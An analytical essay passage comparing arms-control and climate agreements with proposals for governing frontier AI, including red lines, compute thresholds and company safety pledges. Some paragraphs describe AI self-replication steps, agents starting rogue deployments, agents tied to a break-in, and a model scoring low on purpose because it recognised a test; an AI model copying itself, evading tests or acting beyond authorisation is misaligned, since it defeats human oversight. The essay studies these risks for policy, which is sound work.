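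The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an offer of this kind. The United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, would give up its bombs only once an international authority had control of nuclear raw materials and dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its programme while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. It refused, and tested its first bomb three years later.

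Hatz reports several explanations besides the fear of American dominance, including growing hostility between the two countries, secrecy, American domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty. So a fairer plan might also have failed. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Hatz cites the view that this mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible.

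An AI pause would raise the same difficulty if it preserved today's ranking. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is very far behind accepts a mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 4.2 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For evenly matched states, the figure is 1.6. A trailing state with no hope of catching up might still welcome a pause that stopped its rival from winning. But the Soviet Union had good reason to think it could catch up, and so does a country whose models are only months behind.

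The leader may therefore have to offer something in return. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, combines domestic regulation of frontier AI with broad sharing of its benefits and restrictions on supplying essential inputs to states that stay out. Sharing the benefits makes joining more attractive, and the restrictions act like the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions. The restrictions would be weaker against a country that could make enough advanced chips of its own. A club of rich states that controlled the supply would also have trouble persuading other countries that its offer was not another Baruch Plan.

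## Temperature targets, warhead ceilings and capability red lines

Two governments that would both rather have a limit than none still have to agree on where to set it, and usually many limits would suit both. Schelling (1980), an economist, studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He gave puzzles to small, informal groups of people who could not talk to each other. In one, two partners each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, people were asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if neither had been arranged. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

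Schelling called such solutions focal points. People converge on them because each expects the others to do so, and the result need not be fair. In another puzzle, two players won money only if both chose heads or both chose tails. Heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails paid the reverse. Most players chose heads, including most of those who would get the smaller prize. Focal points also depend on who is playing. Schelling's respondents were in New Haven, and he thought this might explain why Grand Central, where trains from New Haven arrive, was a popular choice.

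Schelling argued that negotiators need a focal point where both sides expect concessions to stop, even when they can talk to each other. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but if they retreat to 49, the other side will expect them to keep conceding. A good focal point provides an answer to the question "If not here, where?", and a difference of kind provides a better answer than a difference of degree. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other's troops in the Second World War, largely because of a tacit understanding. Both sides could recognise a rule of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Schelling thought the same of atomic weapons in Korea, where a limit on their size would have been much harder to maintain than not using them at all.

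### How 2°C became the target

The climate convention of 1992 committed governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no number, although the 2°C limit was already in circulation. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the limit back to the economist William Nordhaus, who suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He offered this as a first approximation and called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion.

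In 1990 an international advisory group revived 2°C as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. Five years later, the German government's advisory council on global change derived the same limit from the history of the climate. It put the highest global average temperature of the past 800,000 years or so at about 16.1°C and added a margin of half a degree, giving a maximum of 16.6°C. That was 1.3°C above the 1995 average of 15.3°C. The world had already warmed by 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit on total warming was 2°C. Although the temperature record was scientific evidence, the size of the margin was a judgement, and a margin of one degree would have produced a limit of 2.5°C.

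The council persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, and in 1996 the European Union adopted 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Yet a year later, Jaeger and Jaeger reported that the IPCC had never discussed the target in any of its documents. Nordhaus himself had moved on to comparing the costs and benefits of climate policy, and his calculations supported letting the world warm by about 3.5°C.

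Politics played an even larger part in the choice of 1.5°C. According to the University of Leeds, small island states were urging this limit at Copenhagen, before anyone had made a full scientific assessment of what was safe. *Why 1.5C matters*, an account sympathetic to the islands, describes it as a threshold for survival that was never about feasibility. The 2015 Paris Agreement set the goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC then produced a special report on 1.5°C. In *A history of the 1.5°C target*, Cointe and Guillemot (2023) say the panel thereby endorsed a target that came from the negotiations, and note that the target has since come to look unreachable.

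Pielke asks in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* why governments chose 2°C and not 2.5 or 3. Jaeger and Jaeger largely accept that the evidence does not single out 2°C, but they don't think it has to. They regard the target as a focal point, which works because everyone recognises it, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road more than they need proof that the left is better. Science still limited the choice, since a target of 6°C would have been absurd, but it left room for several round numbers.

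The political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel objected to the 2C target on more practical grounds. Monroe (2014), in *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'*, quotes Kennel: "A temperature goal does not tell what countries should do to achieve it." A government controls its power stations and fuel taxes, while the global temperature depends on what everyone emits and on how strongly the climate responds. Victor and Kennel thought the target let politicians pretend to be acting. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" instead, including the concentration of greenhouse gases and the heat in the oceans.

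Victor and Kennel also complained that surface temperatures had stalled since 1998, but a run of record warm years began almost at once and undermined this argument. In reply to them, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf argued that governments can agree on only a few goals and need a single indicator. Michael Oppenheimer, another climate scientist, pointed out that concentrations are closer than temperature to what people emit but further from the damage they care about. Victor answered in The New York Times (2014) that central banks don't rely on one number either, and that goals change behaviour when they are tied to things governments can alter within a few years. Both sides have a point, because they want to use the number for different purposes. A single temperature target is easy to rally around, but it doesn't specify what any government should do.

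### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

Arms negotiators found a number that did define each side's obligation. Their first attempt, a 1972 agreement, was lopsided. It froze the two sides' missile forces at the levels they had built or were building, which the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control* gives as 2,360 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The United States had military reasons to accept this, including its advantage in heavy bombers, which the freeze left out. But the agreement was hard to defend at home. Congress, led on this point by Senator Henry Jackson, urged that no later treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

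In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on two equal ceilings. One covered all strategic delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missiles and bombers, and the other covered missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Their joint statement, published by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1974), refers to "equality and equal security" and describes both limits but doesn't give the figures. Wyoming Public Media's *The Vladivostok Agreement #470* (2025) gives them as 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles for each side.

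Equality was a focal point in the same way as a $50 share of $100. The two forces differed so much that negotiators could have argued endlessly over a "fair" exchange rate between a heavy Soviet missile and an American bomber. Equal totals avoided the calculation, and either leader could explain them in a sentence. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one of the bargaining sessions, the American side said that whether the Soviet Union had 200 or 300 heavy missiles with multiple warheads would make no strategic difference, but that a limit would have symbolic importance in the United States. Ford wanted to be able to say that he had obtained 200. Brezhnev objected that this would violate equal security.

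The Vladivostok ceilings had no more scientific basis than the 2°C target, and they allowed very large arsenals. They also limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads, so a side could add warheads without exceeding the overall limit. But each government knew how many launchers it could have, whatever the other did. Later treaties between the two countries kept the principle of equal ceilings and eventually applied it to warheads. A climate target would need a second focal point for dividing the effort, and there is no counterpart to an equal split among countries that differ in wealth, population and past emissions.

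### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A climate target would be easier to enforce if everyone knew that the climate would collapse at a certain level of emissions. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether such a threshold would make people cooperate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in Germany, and divided them into groups of ten.

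Each of ten players could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip gave each player €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few, each player lost a further sum, representing a catastrophe. The players first proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding, and then decided how many chips to buy. In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15 per player. In other versions, a computerised wheel picked the loss from between €10 and €20, the threshold from between 100 and 200 chips, or both, after the players had made their choices.

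| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Position of the threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold that would trigger it. With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, the obvious share for each of the ten players was 15, and about half bought exactly that. If nine players bought 15 each, the tenth could either pay €6 for the last 15 or lose €15. The only two failures with a fixed threshold happened because one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

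When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range cut the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group as a whole, but only €0.20 to its buyer, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the ordinary benefit. Players therefore had a reason to propose high targets and leave the buying to others. Most bought less than they had pledged.

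A second paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), examines how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine collective action. In theory, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after subtracting its ordinary benefit. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *W* chips, one more chip reduces the expected loss by €15 divided by *W*, which exceeds €0.95 only when *W* is below about 15.8.

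The students behaved much as predicted. With a range of 10 chips, from 145 to 155, four of the ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. With a range of 20, from 140 to 160, every group failed. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98 per cent with a known threshold to 80 per cent with the narrowest range, 55 per cent with the next and 18 per cent with the widest. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same games, not a replication.

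Governments deal with each other for decades and can punish a partner that breaks its word, unlike the students in these experiments, who played once for a few euros. A threshold whose location is uncertain may also be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing one cooperate more than groups with no threshold. Still, the experiments help explain how almost every country could endorse 2°C and then pledge too little to meet it. Scientists cannot locate the climate's tipping points nearly as precisely as the theory requires, and better research may narrow the range a good deal without changing anyone's behaviour.

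### The call for AI red lines

A capability red line is an AI ability or behaviour that parties agree must not be reached or released. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by two non-profit organisations, asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

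The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

Its organisers hoped that governments would endorse the first lines at a summit in India in February 2026, define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July and start negotiating a treaty by the end of the year. Governments have moved more slowly. According to Brookings, the G7 summit in June adopted nine declarations, including one on children's online safety. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in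 September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed guardrails. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be well after the campaign's deadline. As of early December, governments do not appear to have agreed on any set of red lines of the kind the campaign asked for.

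The campaign sees progress in its workshops in five countries, where participants kept raising the same six areas of concern, ranging from loss of control to the safety of children. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the campaign convened all the workshops and probably attracted people who shared its worries. Agreeing on areas of concern is also easier than agreeing on specific limits. Governments agreed in 1992 that dangerous interference with the climate was unacceptable, but didn't adopt a temperature target at the UN until 2010.

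Scientists and companies have gone further towards setting specific red lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries. In their 2024 Beijing statement, participants called for several red lines, including one against systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight. At a summit in Seoul the same year, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain such thresholds.

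A company threshold usually works like a checkpoint, where a model needs stronger safeguards before the company proceeds. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability is closer to a red line, since the company says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they have passed. The thresholds also differ, so a rival can't easily tell whether another company's "high" means the same as its own.

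In 2024 the United States and China accepted that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. By Schelling's standard, this is the best AI red line so far. Like "no gas", it forbids a whole category, and it would be hard to find another obvious place to stop. But a breach would be harder to detect, because a foreign government could not see what software another country's commanders were relying on, whereas soldiers would have noticed a gas attack.

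Most capability red lines are matters of degree. One of the campaign's examples would forbid the uncontrolled release of systems that find and exploit software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces" defenders' repairs. Another refers to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves. Developers could argue for years about what "systematically" and "significantly" mean while their models kept improving.

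### Who could tell that an AI had copied itself

Self-replication might be a more promising red line if enforcing it only meant checking whether a copy exists. But engineers copy a model's file every time they start the model on another machine, so the campaign's wording forbids systems "capable of" replicating without explicit human authorisation. Somebody therefore has to test for that ability.

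Testers can divide self-replication into steps. The system has to obtain its own model file, find a computer powerful enough to run it, start the copy there, pay for the computing or steal it, and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Testers can set up each step in a sealed network with imitation bank accounts and cloud services, then count how many steps the system completes. The developer is best placed to run this test, which can be done before the system has copied itself in the real world. An outside body would need access to the model, preferably before the company began using it internally.

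Whether a system crosses the red line depends on more than the model's abilities. An agent running on an openly released model can download its own weights from a public website, so the first step takes almost no skill. An agent running on a closed model has to get past the developer's security. Two equally capable systems could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line, and a company could move its model back to the safe side by improving its security.

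The steps also raise the problem of degree again. METR judged early in 2026 that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust. Those agents were at or near the line if replication means starting one unauthorised copy, but still some way short if it means surviving a determined effort to remove the copies. The campaign cites a 2024 Google DeepMind forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI that can replicate and spread across the internet autonomously. Two governments that both accepted this forecast could still disagree about whether a particular model had reached that capability, especially since a model might score low only because it had recognised the test.

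After a breach, a cloud company might notice unexplained traffic or unpaid bills, and a developer might see a very large file leaving its network, but neither would necessarily know what it was seeing. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the agents were running on computers it controlled. Copies on stolen machines in several countries would be harder to find, and nobody could be sure of having found the last one. Discovering a breach this way might help assign blame but could come too late to prevent the harm.

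A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is even harder to test. Researchers can compare how well novices do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model, but they can't have them try to make a real weapon, and they have to decide how much improvement counts as "meaningful". After an outbreak, investigators probably couldn't tell which model had helped.

Governments could address some of this by setting the line well short of the danger and defining it by a procedure. They might agree, for instance, that a developer must stop and admit outside examiners once a model completes four of the five replication steps in a standard test. The choice of four would be arbitrary, as 2°C was, but everyone would know what it meant. Governments could also regulate development and deployment instead of capability. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part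 II)*, argue that governments can constrain both for frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

A procedure would make it certain where the agreed line is, but not where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperated because crossing a known threshold cost them €15. A developer that passed four steps might suffer no consequences, and it and every competitor could reasonably say that one more month of training would add very little risk. The agreement itself would have to impose the penalty as soon as the model reached the agreed score, before anyone could show that the model was dangerous.

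## Binding numerical limits and pledges under review

Governments that have agreed on a limit must still decide what each will commit to. They can accept a binding numerical ceiling on something measurable, such as warheads or tonnes of greenhouse gas. Or they can use pledge-and-review, in which each party sets its own commitment and reports on it, and the parties review the reports together. Climate negotiators chose ceilings at Kyoto in 1997 and switched to pledges in Paris in 2015. AI policy already contains weak versions of pledges, and some people want a very strict ceiling.

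### What ceilings leave out

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialised countries an emissions budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012. Negotiators set each budget as a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990: 92 per cent for the European Union, 93 for the United States (which never ratified), 100 for Russia and 110 for Iceland. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period (5 × 92 million). It could emit more if it bought unused allowances from another country or paid for cuts in a developing one. If it still exceeded its budget, it had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, and it lost the right to sell allowances.

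The penalty was weak because countries had not yet negotiated the next period's budgets, so one that expected to be penalised could hold out for a larger budget. It could also leave on a year's notice, as Canada decided to do in 2011. The budgets also had gaps. Each country counted only emissions on its own territory and left out fuel for international flights and shipping. If a steelworks moved from Germany to China, Germany's total fell, even though China, which had no target, could burn just as much coal to make the same steel. Economists disagree about how much industry moved because of climate policy and how much for cheaper labour, but Germany's total would have fallen either way.

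SALT I, the first product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, included a 1972 freeze on missile forces. The freeze limited launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, because satellites could photograph them. It did not limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites could not see.

*warheads = launchers × warheads on each launcher*

With the number of missile launchers frozen, both sides put more warheads on each missile. The United States put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its heaviest missiles, and once it had a version that carried ten warheads, those silos could hold 3,080. The freeze therefore did little to limit the damage either side could do. Strategists also worried that the added warheads made striking first more tempting, since one missile could now destroy several of the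 enemy's.

The United States had begun deploying multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, before SALT I, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and would probably have continued without an agreement. A companion treaty signed on the same day as SALT I tightly limited missile defences, which removed much of the original reason for these missiles, but both sides kept adding warheads. They did not sign a treaty capping warheads until START I in 1991. Even New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

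A numerical limit has to apply to something inspectors can count, which is often only a proxy for the harm. Anyone who still wants the forbidden result can then invest in whatever the limit doesn't cover. A limit on a proxy can still be worth having if the other route is slower or more expensive, and a later treaty can close the gap, as one did for warheads after 19 years.

### The Paris cycle

The Paris Agreement makes the procedure binding but lets each government decide what to pledge. Every party must submit a pledge every five years and report on its emissions and progress, usually every two years. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them. Every five years, starting in 2023, a global stocktake compares countries' combined efforts with the temperature goals. Governments are supposed to take the result into account when they write their next pledges,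 each of which should go further than the last.

A country that misses its target does not violate the Paris Agreement. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Shortly before the agreement was adopted, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They insisted on "should" because a binding target might have needed the Senate's approval.

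The cycle relies on embarrassment, pressure from voters and evidence that other countries are acting too. The stocktake reduces the embarrassment because it assesses only the collective effort and does not name countries that fall behind. The pledges are also hard to compare because some governments promised to cut total emissions and others promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output. A government that pledged a 20 per cent cut per unit of output can meet its pledge while its total emissions rise by 4 per cent, if output grows by 30 per cent. These looser terms attracted nearly every country to the agreement, including the large developing economies that had no target under Kyoto.

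### When keeping a promise proves little

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, which led some scholars to conclude that clear rules and practical help matter more than punishment. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed that conclusion in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states tend to join treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore show only that a treaty is shallow. Downs and his colleagues preferred to judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

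Russia's Kyoto target had almost no depth. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but they had already fallen by about a third after its industry collapsed with the Soviet Union, so it could comply without doing anything. A hypothetical country that would have cut emissions by 10 per cent anyway, pledges 30 and manages 25 has broken its promise. It would rank below Russia on compliance, even though the treaty may have produced an extra cut of 15 percentage points.

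Promises of deeper cuts also need stronger enforcement. Suppose each further cut costs more than the last, so that the total cost rises with the square of the cut's size. A country that breaks a promise to cut twice as much then saves four times as much, so the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught) must be four times as large to deter it. The success of a shallow treaty without penalties is therefore little evidence that a deep one would succeed without them.

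Supporters of shallow treaties can reply that such treaties may become stricter over time. The 1987 Montreal Protocol initially required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and three years later its members agreed to phase them out. But the protocol included trade sanctions from the start.

### Compute thresholds that trigger duties

Some AI laws use numerical thresholds to trigger duties rather than to set limits. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework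 explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, which makes it hard to regulate dangerous capabilities directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use compute as a proxy because they can apply a compute threshold before training begins. The threshold also spares small developers, since few companies can afford the largest runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Belfield suggests that the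 duties could grow over time, from notifying the government to submitting a risk assessment, and eventually to getting a regulator's approval before training. Requiring approval would make the threshold work much like a ceiling on compute with exceptions.

Setting a threshold at the wrong level does less harm when the threshold only triggers duties than when it is a ceiling on what developers may build. If a trigger is too low, the developer of a harmless model has some extra work, and under the EU AI Act the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. A ceiling that is too low forbids useful models, and one that is too high allows models that could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

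### A draft treaty with a ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that accepts the drawbacks of a low limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

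The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities.

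Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power together than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an advanced Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach 10²² operations. The chip limit would therefore do much more to prevent secret breaches of the ban than to prevent unapproved runs in the middle range.

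The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. States outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Against a state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. These measures are far harsher than Kyoto's penalty. By Downs and his colleagues' argument they would have to be, because the draft asks countries to give up something they badly want, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, and suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

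### How better algorithms and later computing erode the numbers

A limit on training compute has the same fault as a limit on launchers. What a developer gets from a training run depends on the number of operations and on how well its algorithms use them:

*effective compute = operations × efficiency of the algorithms*

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have historically fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what now takes 10²⁶. To stop capability from rising, governments would have to cut both the FLOP ceiling and the chip limit by two-thirds every year. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to fewer than two after two years, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language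 models, is estimated to have cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, which left little time to adjust.

Thresholds that trigger duties also become less effective over time, since increasingly capable models can stay below them. Yet Belfield expects the 10²⁶ threshold to rise, because it is meant to catch only the few companies at the frontier as it advances. MIRI's ceiling would have to fall, because it is meant to stop everyone short of a fixed level of danger. A single number in an AI treaty could not serve both purposes for long. A ceiling that moves every year would also be a poor focal point, because each adjustment would reopen the negotiation.

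Developers can also use more compute after training. A model can reason about a problem for longer, or make a thousand attempts and keep the best, without adding to its training total. This is the closest parallel to putting more warheads on a missile. California's law closes part of the gap by counting later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but it does not count the computing a model uses to answer questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive measures. They give this as a reason to stop early.

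To limit algorithmic improvements, the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though that small number would be less reassuring if AI systems could do the research themselves.

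Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but their ceiling on computing power would fail without it, because better algorithms would let developers do more under the same limit. Restricting research at least addresses the kind of gap that SALT I left open. But inspectors would have to look for ideas, which are much harder to count than missile silos, and a government could use the same powers against scientists it disliked. They reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more dangerously.

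### Company promises as pledge-and-review

No government has adopted a ceiling like MIRI's. AI companies' commitments look much more like Paris pledges. The 20 companies that joined the voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks and set risk thresholds. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, so this is not a deep commitment. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had still published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

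| Step | Paris Agreement | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Government sets its own target every five years | Company writes its own framework and revises it when it likes |
| Report | Regular, under common rules | Largely up to the company, except where a law requires it |
| Review | Experts and other governments | Mainly outside researchers using public documents |
| Stocktake | Every five years | None |
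| Next pledge | Should be stronger | May be weaker |

Anthropic moved early with its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 after three revisions in ten weeks. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, and Anthropic publishes its changes. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

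A company's fear of being the only one to stop is a reasonable argument for letting it relax its standards when a competitor does. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by the whole United States might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But if every company may relax its standards this way, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues warn of a similar problem with frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

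Companies sometimes restrain themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay is better evidence of restraint than a published promise because it costs money, but Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

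Anthropic also sets itself dated safety goals. In February 2026 it promised to develop an internal method of getting past its own chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on 6 October. Finishing nearly three months early could mean the company worked fast or the goal was easy. Anthropic had described its confidence as moderate and the goal as a research problem, which suggests the goal was not easy, but the company itself set the goal, ran the comparison and reported the result.

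The European Union has given this kind of pledge a form of legal backing that the Seoul commitments and the Paris targets lack. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral have signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act, so the pledge is a way of meeting an existing obligation.

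### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero.

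A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the promises were also a poor fit for some companies, since several of the 16 mostly don't develop their own models. Nor can the study show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because a company may score well for doing what it had always planned to do. This is the problem of depth again. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promise made a difference.

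Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure what the companies promise, not whether they keep their promises. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could promise much more by adopting practices already in other frameworks. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, which makes those promises almost impossible to break.

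SaferAI measured the frameworks against a standard its own researchers had helped write, and companies new to risk management were bound to do badly compared with airlines. The low totals are therefore less informative than the gap between 18 and 54.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' practices as well as their promises. In July 2026 its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework two years later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. The three companies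 that failed had not answered the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect secrecy. The finding about weaker pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### The White House Accord

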